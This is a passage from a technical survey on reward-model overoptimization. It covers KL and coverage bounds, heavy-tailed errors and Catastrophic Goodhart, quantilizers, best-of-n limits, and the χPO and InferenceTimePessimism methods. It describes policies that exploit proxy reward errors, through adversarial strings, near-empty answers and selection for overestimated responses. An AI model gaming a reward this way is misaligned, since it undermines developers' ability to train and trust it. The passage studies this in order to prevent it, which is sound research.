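$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{s(\hat r-\mathbb{E}\hat r)}\Big] \le \frac{s^2\sigma_r^2}{2(1-cs)} \quad \text{for } 0 < s < 1/c.$$

The limit on the gain is then $\sigma_r\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}} + c\,\mathrm{KL}$, and the limit on the error has the same form. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $c = 0.2$, best-of-100 can raise the average error by up to 2.07 points instead of 1.34. The second term becomes the larger one as the divergence grows.

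The formula for best-of-n comes from the ranks of the responses. Let $u$ be the share of the reference policy's responses that score below the chosen one. If scores never tie, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw and has density $nu^{n-1}$ for the best of $n$. The divergence is

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Ties can only make the divergence smaller. Mroueh's proof covers this case by assuming that, among responses with the same score, both policies produce the same proportions.

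An upper limit on proxy reward bounds how far the policy can move under a KL penalty, although it doesn't protect the true reward. At the optimum for penalty strength $\lambda$, the proxy gain is at least $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$, since otherwise the reference policy would score higher on the penalized objective. With Mroueh's limit, this gives $\mathrm{KL} \le 2\sigma_r^2/\lambda^2$. If $\sigma_r = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the policy stays within 8 nats, so an error with $\sigma = 0.5$ rises by at most 2 points on average. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) derives the same square-root limit on the gain but assumes sub-Gaussian rewards under every policy, which is more than the proof needs.

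If the proxy scores are exactly normal, the optimal policy raises the proxy reward by $\sigma_r\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ and the true reward by at least $(\sigma_r - \sigma)\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The policy is therefore never worse than the reference policy as long as $\sigma < \sigma_r$.

Mroueh's transfer from proxy to true reward for best-of-n assumes a small uniform error, which real reward models don't have. For the KL-penalized optimum, Mroueh proves a version without that assumption:

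$$\text{gain in true reward} \le \text{gain in proxy reward} - \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[e^{(e-\bar e)/\lambda}\Big],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the policy that would be optimal if one could train on the true reward with the same penalty. The last term is a kind of average error in which the largest errors count most. If the true reward and the error are independent and normal with variance 1, and $\lambda = 1$, the proxy gains 2 points and the subtracted term is 0.5. The true reward then gains at most 1.5 points, and its actual gain is 1. This result explains how overestimation holds the true reward back, but only the lower bound from the tails of the error rules out a large loss.

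### Smoothness from one token to the next

Smoothness over text can still help to establish that the error is sub-Gaussian. Let the reference policy write a response of $T$ tokens, and after each token calculate the average error of the finished response given the text so far:

$$M_t = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e(x,y) \mid y_1,\dots,y_t\big].$$

This sequence starts at $\bar e$ and ends at the error of the finished response. It is a martingale, which means that its expected next value always equals its current value. Suppose that, whatever the text so far, the possible values of $M_{t+1}$ lie within an interval of width $c$. By Hoeffding's lemma, each token then adds at most $s^2c^2/8$ to the logarithm in the sub-Gaussian condition. Adding up the $T$ tokens gives the Azuma-Hoeffding bound,

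$$\sigma^2 = \frac{Tc^2}{4}.$$

With $T = 500$ and $c = 0.1$, $\sigma$ is about 1.12, and best-of-100 raises the average error by at most 3.0 points. This bound holds even if the tokens are not independent. The worst possible response could still have an error up to 50 points from the average, but reaching 50 requires all 500 tokens to be unfavorable. The covering argument had to allow for that full error, whereas here $\sigma$ grows only with the square root of the length.

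This kind of smoothness is also easier to satisfy than a Lipschitz condition under edit distance. Deleting "not" from the finished sentence "Do not mix bleach and ammonia" reverses its meaning. But if the reference policy writes "Do" without "not", it will usually continue with different advice, so the expected error may barely change.

The condition also applies to the error, not the reward. If a wrong dose lowers both the true reward and the proxy by 8 points, the error stays the same. So a proxy that matches every sharp change in quality satisfies the condition even though neither reward is smooth.

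The bound becomes weak when a single token determines the true reward and the proxy score doesn't reflect its effect. For example, the choice between "5 mg" and "50 mg" might move the expected error by 8 points, while every other token has a width of 0.1.

| Response | $\sigma$ | Largest rise in average error, best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ordinary tokens | 1.12 | 3.0 |
| 2,000 ordinary tokens | 2.24 | 6.0 |
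| 500 tokens, one of them decisive | 4.15 | 11.2 |
| The same, if the wrong dose has a probability of 0.1% | 2.42 | 6.5 |

The decisive token contributes more to $\sigma^2$ than the other 499 together. Making the wrong dose rarer shrinks this contribution only logarithmically. A softmax gives every token some probability, so the width must also cover tokens that the reference policy almost never chooses, unless the sampling method excludes them.

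An ordinary reward model learns only from its output at the last token, and its outputs at earlier tokens are mostly noise. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss: the squared difference between each intermediate output and the final score, and the squared difference between neighboring outputs. Ideally, the output at each token then equals the expected final score given the text so far.

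| Reward model | Accuracy at last token | Accuracy halfway through | Mean squared change per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, ordinary | 90.3% | 52.0% | 4.27 |
| Qwen3 8B, with penalties | 90.4% | 74.3% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3 32B, ordinary | 93.5% | 60.1% | 0.99 |
| Qwen3 32B, with penalties | 93.6% | 88.9% | 0.01 |

For the larger model with penalties, the typical change is about 0.1 per token. Zero-mean steps of that size require a width of at least 0.2, which would make $\sigma$ at least 2.2 for 500 tokens. This comparison is rough because the measurements are average changes in the score, while the condition bounds the worst-case change in its error. The expectation also depends on what generates the rest of the response, which in Nikulkov's offline training is whatever produced the training data. Nikulkov finds that the trained outputs only approximate conditional expectations.

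Even a well-trained reward model's score can change a lot at a single token. In a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered afterwards. Penalizing score changes between tokens discourages such drops, and Nikulkov acknowledges that this trades off against accuracy. Extreme smoothness did not ensure accuracy in the experiments, where another method, ImplicitPRM, had a mean squared change of 0.00 on Qwen3 8B but ranked only 83.0% of the pairs of finished responses correctly.

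### Heavy tails and Catastrophic Goodhart

If the error has a heavy upper tail, the average of $e^{s(e-\bar e)}$ is infinite for every positive $s$, so the KL bound gives no limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a better proof would not supply one. If the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy reaches any given average reward, however high, with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

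The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of responses scoring above $t$ to $a/t$, keeping their proportions. These responses add roughly $a$ points or more to the average. If the reference policy exceeds $t$ with probability $p_t$, the divergence is approximately

$$\frac{a}{t}\,\log\frac{a/t}{p_t}.$$

Under a heavy tail, $-\log p_t$ grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so the KL divergence needed falls to zero as $t$ rises. The table gives the KL divergence needed to add about 10 points in this way for three tails.

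| Chance of exceeding $t$ | $t = 100$ | $t = 1{,}000$ | $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t^{-3}$ (heavy) | 1.06 nats | 0.15 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| $e^{-t}$ (exponential) | 9.7 nats | 9.9 nats | 10.0 nats |
| $e^{-t^2/2}$ (like a normal distribution) | 500 nats | 5,000 nats | 5,000,000 nats |

A language model can carry out this construction because it generates text only by appending tokens, and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true reward is light-tailed, a KL divergence near zero keeps the average true reward near its starting value, so nearly all the gain in proxy reward is error.

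The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues expect that in ordinary RLHF the proxy reward and the divergence would more likely grow together, which would allow true reward to grow too. They consider the failure more likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target, because making rare errors more extreme then raises the proxy reward while adding little KL divergence.

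With only finitely many possible inputs, a reward model's scores can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its actual range. For example, if the $t^{-3}$ tail in the table continued only to scores slightly above 100, raising the mean score by 10 points would still take just over 1 nat of KL divergence. Clipping the scores limits how high they can go, but Kwa and colleagues warn that it can distort goals whose true value is heavy-tailed, such as trading profits.

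For light tails the theory is more encouraging. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. The reason is easiest to see for tails lighter than any exponential. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by

$$e^{\hat r/\lambda} = e^{r/\lambda}\,e^{e/\lambda}.$$

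If the error is independent of the true reward, the second factor doesn't affect the true reward's distribution, which shifts exactly as it would without any error. If the true reward is normally distributed with variance 1, its mean rises by $1/\lambda$, however large the error's variance is.

Kwa and colleagues also analyzed an optimizer that keeps only responses scoring above a threshold, which resembles best-of-n with a large $n$. If the errors are independent of the true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward returns to its starting value as the threshold rises, because the highest scores come almost entirely from extreme errors. Best-of-n therefore doesn't avoid the problem, even though its proxy reward grows slowly.

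### The price of an adversarial string

Kwa and colleagues then examined two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens had heavier tails than a normal distribution, but the tests were inconclusive about whether the tails were heavy in the strict sense.

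Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring token sequences with an adversarial optimization method. The best one scored 2.24, while the Llama model's own texts averaged −0.33. Its log probability under the Llama model was −1,339.7, or about −10 per token, which makes it roughly as unlikely as random tokens. Suppose a policy outputs this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the Llama model. The divergence is then approximately

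$$0.01 \times \big(\log 0.01 + 1{,}339.7\big) = 13.35 \text{ nats},$$

while the average score rises by only $0.01 \times (2.24 + 0.33) \approx 0.026$ points. With the same 13.35 nats, an optimizer could instead keep only the best of more than a million ordinary responses. The string is a very bad bargain, and the KL penalty would stop a policy from using it.

The calculation depends on the string being so improbable. If the reference policy gives some worthless stock phrase as its whole answer once in 1,000 times, a policy that gives it every time has a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats from the reference. The collapses in which policies learned to write near-empty answers were failures of this kind, which require much less divergence. The search also covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and Kwa and colleagues measured the reward rather than its error. They note that a light-tailed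 reward suggests a light-tailed error but does not prove it, since heavy tails in the error and the true reward can cancel.

A different divergence can keep heavy tails under control. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, consider rewards whose chance of exceeding $t$ in size is at most $2e^{-(t/K)^\theta}$. A value of $\theta = 2$ is the sub-Gaussian case, and values below 1 allow heavy tails. They replace KL with the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha > 1$,

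$$D_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha}\right],$$

which penalizes large density ratios much more strongly. The gain in reward is then at most of order $(D_\alpha + \text{constant})^{1/\theta}$, so it stays finite at any fixed divergence. The same argument applies to the error. However, the constants keep the bound well above zero even when the two policies are identical, so it rules out catastrophes without guaranteeing that small policy changes do little harm.

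The researchers made the tails heavier by raising the size of each proxy score to a power of up to 10 while keeping its sign. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but generally rose and leveled off with Rényi penalties. The transformation doesn't change how responses rank, so best-of-n would have chosen the same responses with or without it. Heavy tails in the proxy score are thus a particular danger for methods that use the size of the score, such as KL-penalized reinforcement learning.

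### When the error depends on quality

Light tails limit how fast the average error can rise, but they don't determine whether the true reward goes up or down. If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, Kwa and colleagues' theorem would rule out the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and quality is the likely explanation, because responses with large errors may also have features that people dislike.

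El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the correlation between proxy and goal among the responses with the highest proxy scores, mostly assuming that the error is independent of the goal. In a weak Goodhart effect this correlation falls to about zero, and in a strong one it becomes negative. For a goal distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 and an exponential error, the average goal value rises and then levels off as fewer responses are kept. With a power-law error, the average rises and then falls back to its starting value. In the power-law case, the strong effect can begin once the share of responses kept is about as small as the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. Even if proxy and goal have an overall correlation of 0.99, that share is about the top 14%.

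They also constructed a much worse case by no longer requiring the error to be independent of the goal. The error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heavier for worse outcomes. As selection becomes stricter, the average value of the goal among the selected outcomes falls without limit. Checking the error's mean and variance at each level of the goal would not reveal the problem.

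Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more systematically. They reserve "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its minimum, and "benign" for cases where the correlation vanishes but the goal still reaches its maximum. If the goal $G$ and the error $\xi$ are jointly normal with mean zero, and the proxy exceeds a high threshold $m$, the average goal is approximately

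$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Cov}(G,\xi)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\xi) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(G,\xi)}\; m.$$

They conclude that dependence does not change the benign outcome when both tails are light. In their example where dependence has a strong effect, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is close to zero. A lighter tail then makes the goal fall faster. If the error's density falls as $x^{-3}$ from 1 upwards, the average goal is about 0.01 once the proxy exceeds 10. With $x^{-5}$, it is about 0.0001.

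The reassuring result for light tails depends on two assumptions. One is that the goal has a larger variance than the error, which keeps the numerator positive. If instead the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.8, the fraction is −0.57, so each extra point of proxy reward lowers true reward by 0.57 points. A developer would easily notice such a proxy, because it already ranks ordinary responses mostly in the wrong order.

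A more serious problem is that, without joint normality, the true reward can stop growing even when all tails are light. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is standard normal and the proxy adds normal noise with variance 4, but only when the true reward lies between −1 and 1. They calculate that the average true reward goes to 0 under strict selection. It stops growing, but the correct limit is 1, because among the noisy responses, those with the highest true reward need the least noise to reach a high score.

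Moving the noise to bad responses makes selection harmful. Let the proxy equal the true reward except when the true reward is between −3 and −2, where the proxy adds the same noise. The noise affects only 2% of responses, and the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.96.

| Proxy score above | Share of responses kept | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 43 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 1 in 700 | 2.94 |
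| 4 | 1 in 20,000 | 1.86 |
| 5 | 1 in 300,000 | −1.57 |

Overoptimization occurs here even though the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. The bound $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ still holds, but the error's sub-Gaussian parameter $\sigma$ is 2, while its standard deviation is only 0.29, so the bound is too large to rule out the collapse.

Something similar happens with real reward models. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If both groups have normally distributed scores with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$, the group with the larger standard deviation eventually wins. When correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers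 vary more, accuracy rises at first and later falls towards zero. The two maxima draw level when

$$\log n \approx \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

With a lead of 2 points and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, this happens at about 3,000 samples.

They tested six reward models, including four from the 2025 Skywork-Reward-V2 series, on 10,000 responses to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems. Correct answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases, but the scores of wrong answers often had the larger variance. Some problems showed the predicted decline, and a rule that estimates the turning point from the scores alone then improved accuracy and saved samples.

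### Tail measurements on recent reward models

In measurements on ordinary text, scores from reward models of 2025 and 2026 mostly appear to have light tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on partial solutions to competition problems. The full set of scores was skewed and often had several peaks, but the top 20% closely followed a normal curve in every example. Zhang and Li's group likewise describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts.

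Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores of 8,192 responses to each of four prompts and found that the distributions need not be normal. Christian and colleagues found a long right tail in the scores that reward models gave to every token in the vocabulary as a one-word answer. When Zhang and Li's group trained a policy with a version of the TOMPA attack, the Skywork model's scores had a heavier upper tail under a KL penalty than under a Rényi penalty. The last two results concern text that no ordinary reference policy produces, so they don't give the $\sigma$ in the bound.

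Estimating a tail is also difficult. A common tool is the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values in a sample to estimate how slowly the tail falls. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) applies it to each prompt to decide how cautiously to select responses, and notes that using only a few top values makes the estimate noisy, while using many brings in responses from outside the tail. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns that apparent heavy tails can be false positives.

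Nearly all these studies measure scores, but the guarantee depends on the tail of the error. The data of Yano and colleagues come closest to showing that tail, because an answer to their problems is either right or wrong. Within the group of right answers, and within the group of wrong ones, the error is the score minus a constant, so the error and the score have the same tail. They report that standard distributions fit the scores reasonably well. For open-ended text, where the true reward is a human judgment, there seems to be no published measurement of the error's tail as of December 2026.

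A sample of 10,000 responses also gives little information about events rarer than one in 10,000. A policy 10 nats from the reference policy can draw all its responses from a set that the reference policy samples only about once in 22,000 draws. Claiming that the error is sub-Gaussian at that distance therefore requires extrapolating beyond the data, unless a token-by-token argument or a known bound on the scores supports the claim.

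## Average error, coverage and bounds that need no smoothness

KL divergence limits only the average logarithm of the density ratio, so the bound $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ requires knowing how often extreme errors occur. With a limit on the density ratio itself, a bound requires only the average error on the reference policy's responses, which a developer can estimate by labeling a few thousand of them.

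### Limiting how much likelier a response can become

Suppose no response is more than $B$ times likelier under the new policy $\pi$ than under the reference policy. Then for any quantity $c(y)$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; B\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,c(y) = B\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c].$$

If the absolute reward error averages 0.02 under the reference policy and $B = 10$, it averages at most 0.2 under the new policy. The proof does not compare texts or limit the size of any single error.

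Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an optimizer built around this limit. It ranks the reference policy's responses by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, so $B = 1/q$. According to MIRI's summary of the work, *New paper* (2015), the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the reference distribution, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with the same limit on cost. The cost can reach this limit if 1% of the reference policy's responses are flawed and the proxy ranks them above all others, because a 0.01-quantilizer then returns only flawed responses.

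Best-of-n has $B = n$, because it can return a response only if at least one of the $n$ draws produced it, and the probability of that is at most $n$ times the response's original probability. The same holds for any other rule that picks one of $n$ draws. A quantilizer with $q = 1/n$ has the same $B$ but a higher average proxy reward, because it always picks from the top $1/n$ of responses, while the best of 100 draws misses the top 1% about 37% of the time.

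The condition that $c$ is never negative matters if one applies the inequality to the signed error. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when a guarantee remains. If the proxy never underestimates a response by more than $u$ and its average error under the reference policy is at most $k$, the average error under a quantilizer is at most

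$$\frac{k}{q} + \frac{1-q}{q}\,u.$$

With $k = 0.05$ and $q = 0.1$, this is 0.5 for $u = 0$ and 0.95 for $u = 0.05$. If underestimates have no limit, they can cancel large overestimates in the average, and the quantilizer may then select the overestimated responses. Carey proved that when errors are unlimited in both directions, only plain imitation of the reference policy has any guarantee. Averaging the absolute or squared error prevents cancellation because neither can be negative.

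Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks with deliberately wrong proxies. In all three tasks, the quantilizers achieved more true reward than reinforcement-learning agents trained on the proxy. But they clearly beat imitation in only one, where the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and only when they imitated the top 1% of demonstrations. The guarantee applied only to the pinball task, where quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The trained networks only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes.

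### Squared error and coverage

The factor $B$ depends on the single response whose probability rises most. Coverage averages the density ratio instead:

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^2\right] = 1 + \chi^2,$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence. Coverage is 1 for the reference policy and never exceeds $B$. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the average squared error under the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

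$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|e|\right] \le \varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}.$$

For best-of-n, the density $nu^{n-1}$ of the chosen response's rank gives $C = n^2/(2n-1)$, or roughly $n/2$, and ties can only lower it.

To compare the two limits, suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that 1% of responses have a true reward of 0 but a proxy score of 1. The proxy scores all others correctly, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the average absolute error is 0.01.

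| $n$ | Actual average error of best-of-n | Limit from $B = n$ | Limit from $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 2.24 |

From about $n = 200$, the limit $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$ exceeds 1 and is vacuous. In this example, the lack of a guarantee reflects a real failure of best-of-$n$, since best-of-1,000 almost always returns a worthless response.

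The zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, so the rise in average error is often more useful than its level. If the error has standard deviation $s$ under the reference policy, the same argument gives

$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\ge\; \text{gain in proxy reward} - s\sqrt{C(\pi)-1}.$$

Suppose the proxy scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and $s = 0.5$. The guaranteed gain peaks at 0.52 points with seven or eight samples and disappears by 40 samples. If we also assume that the error is sub-Gaussian, best-of-100 is still guaranteed a gain of 1.16 points.

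When rare errors are large, coverage gives a better bound than KL divergence. In the earlier example of a proxy that overrates one response in a million by 20 points, $s$ is 0.02, and coverage limits the rise in error under best-of-100 to 0.14 points. The KL limit is about 10 points, because it also has to hold for policies that concentrate on those rare responses, which best-of-100 cannot do.

### A loss that no algorithm can avoid

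Could a cleverer algorithm get more out of the same proxy? Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied algorithms that draw responses from the reference policy and see their probabilities and proxy scores. They measured the loss relative to a comparison policy $\pi^*$ with coverage $C^*$, which can be any good policy. For any algorithm and any $C^* \ge 16$ that some policy attains, they constructed a case with average squared error $\varepsilon^2$ in which

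$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C^*\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $C^* = 100$, the unavoidable loss is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A simple example shows where such a limit comes from. Suppose 1% of responses form an unusual group. The proxy scores every response 0.5, which is correct outside the group, but inside it the true reward is either always 1 or always 0. In both cases the average squared error is $0.01 \times 0.25$, so $\varepsilon = 0.05$. An algorithm gets the same scores in both cases and has to choose some probability $p$ of using the group. If the group is good, the algorithm loses $0.5(1-p)$ compared with always using it, and if the group is bad, it loses $0.5p$ compared with never using it. Whatever $p$ is, one of these losses is at least 0.25, and only more information about the true reward would help.

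Best-of-n can do much worse than this limit. For rewards between 0 and $R$ and a sufficiently large $n$, Huang, Block and colleagues proved that its loss is at most of order

$$\frac{R\,C^*\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

The first term is the risk of not drawing a good response, and the second is the loss from selecting for errors. With $R = 1$, $C^* = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and hidden constants of 1, the sum reaches its minimum of roughly 0.3 at a few hundred samples and exceeds 1 at 10,000. The unavoidable loss is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^*}$, which is 0.03 here.

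A tighter proof could not close this gap, because there are cases with small $C^*$ in which the loss of best-of-n grows like $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors. For every $n$ there is also a case with a loss of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. When $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ is 0.01, ten times $\varepsilon$. A larger $n$ makes it more likely that a good response is among the draws, but it also weakens the protection against errors, and nobody knows the best value of $n$ for a given prompt.

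Best-of-n is close to optimal when the largest density ratio of the comparison policy, $C^*_\infty$, is not much larger than its average, $C^*$. A well-chosen $n$ then reduces the loss to order $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^*_\infty}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Problems with right and wrong answers meet this condition. If 5% of the reference policy's responses are correct, a policy that returns only these, in their original proportions, makes each of them 20 times as likely, so both quantities equal 20.

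### A penalty on coverage

The algorithm that Huang, Block and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on coverage:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \frac{\beta}{2}\big(C(\pi)-1\big), \qquad \text{solved by}\quad \pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\left\{0,\; \frac{\hat r(y)-m}{\beta}\right\}.$$

The cutoff $m$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose four equally common responses have scores of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and $\beta = 0.2$. The cutoff is then 0.4, and the four responses get probabilities of 0%, 0%, 25% and 75%.

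Under a coverage penalty, the density ratio grows linearly with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. Suppose ordinary responses are worth 0.5 and scored correctly, but one response in 1,000 is worthless and has a score of 1. With a KL penalty of strength 0.05, the optimal policy returns the worthless response 96% of the time. A coverage penalty with $\beta = 0.05$ limits this to 1.1%. The drawback is that an equally rare response that really was worth 1 would also be returned only 1.1% of the time.

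The proof of the guarantee splits the loss into three parts, as the proof from uniform error did. Errors on the comparison policy's responses contribute at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^*}$. The optimized policy gives up at most $\frac{\beta}{2}(C^* - C(\pi))$ of proxy reward because of the penalty, and errors on its own responses contribute at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}$. Whatever $C(\pi)$ is, $\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)} - \frac{\beta}{2}C(\pi)$ cannot exceed $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$. Therefore

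$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \;\le\; \varepsilon\sqrt{C^*} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,C^* + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

Choosing $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C^*}$ reduces the right-hand side to $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C^*}$, eight times the lower limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $C^* = 10$, the loss is at most 0.063. A poor choice of $\beta$ loosens this bound, for example to 0.28 at $\beta = 0.05$.

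The real algorithm has only samples, so it first draws $n$ responses and calculates the cutoff $m$ from their scores. It then goes through draws one at a time, accepts each with probability proportional to $\max\{0, \hat r - m\}$, and returns the first one accepted. In the example with four responses, it always accepts the best and accepts the second best a third of the time. The number of samples needed is of order $R/\beta$, up to a logarithmic factor, while a KL penalty would need up to $e^{R/\beta}$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, $R/\beta$ is 20 and $e^{R/\beta}$ is about 485 million. Drawing more samples than needed never pushes the loss above the bound, although quality can still fall if the loss was below the bound.

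In experiments on mathematics and chemistry questions, Huang, Block and colleagues drew about 20,000 responses per prompt and compared the algorithm with best-of-8,192. The table shows how much each method changed the reference policy's accuracy, as a percentage of its original accuracy, for the smallest and largest of four reward models.

| Reference policy and task | Smallest: best-of-n | Smallest: pessimism | Largest: best-of-n | Largest: pessimism |
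|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, grade-school math | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Llama 3 3B, grade-school math | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |
| Mistral 7B, grade-school math | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Mistral 7B, competition math | −20.1 | +10.3 | +102.1 | +91.4 |

Best-of-n made these policies worse with the smallest reward model, and pessimism prevented this. With the largest reward model, pessimism improved them less than best-of-n did. The comparison gives pessimism an advantage, because the researchers chose the best $\beta$ for each case but kept $n$ fixed. With a well-chosen $n$, the two methods performed similarly, as the theory predicts for answers that are simply right or wrong.

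### Coverage penalties during training

A coverage penalty can also be part of training. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) introduced χPO, a modification of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Because the KL-penalized optimum ties each response's reward to the log of its density ratio $z$, DPO treats the scaled $\log z$ as the reward and fits it to the comparisons. χPO replaces $\log z$ with $z + \log z$. The added $z$ comes from the coverage penalty. χPO keeps the logarithm because a coverage penalty alone can set probabilities to zero, which would make it impossible to recover the reward from the policy.

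The guarantee for χPO rests on the following assumptions:

- The comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, with both responses drawn from the reference policy.
- The true reward lies between 0 and $R$.
- The set $\Pi$ of policies that training can produce contains the optimal one for the combined penalty.
- The rewards implied by any of these policies differ by at most $V$ between two responses.

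With $k$ comparisons, a suitable $\beta$ and probability $1-\delta$, the loss relative to a policy with coverage $C^*$ is at most of order

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^* \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{k}}.$$

χPO's guarantee requires coverage only of the comparison policy, not of every policy in the set. Earlier practical methods had no such guarantee. Huang, Zhan and colleagues constructed an example in which χPO's loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$, while DPO's shrinks only like $1/\log k$, whatever its penalty. They also proved that no guarantee of this kind is possible if preferences can form cycles, so that no reward function explains them.

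The theorem's sample requirement is impractically large for a language model. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters can represent up to $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ policies, so $\log|\Pi|$ is about $10^{10}$. With $V = R = 1$, $C^* = 10$ and hidden constants of 1, guaranteeing a loss of 0.1 would require about 600 trillion comparisons. Networks often learn from far less data than such counts imply, but the theorem does not explain why. The factor $e^{2R}$, like the exponential in Nika and colleagues' bound, arises because the Bradley-Terry loss flattens for large score differences.

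The experiments used a summarization task and measured how often a policy's summaries won against reference summaries.

| Penalty strength | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

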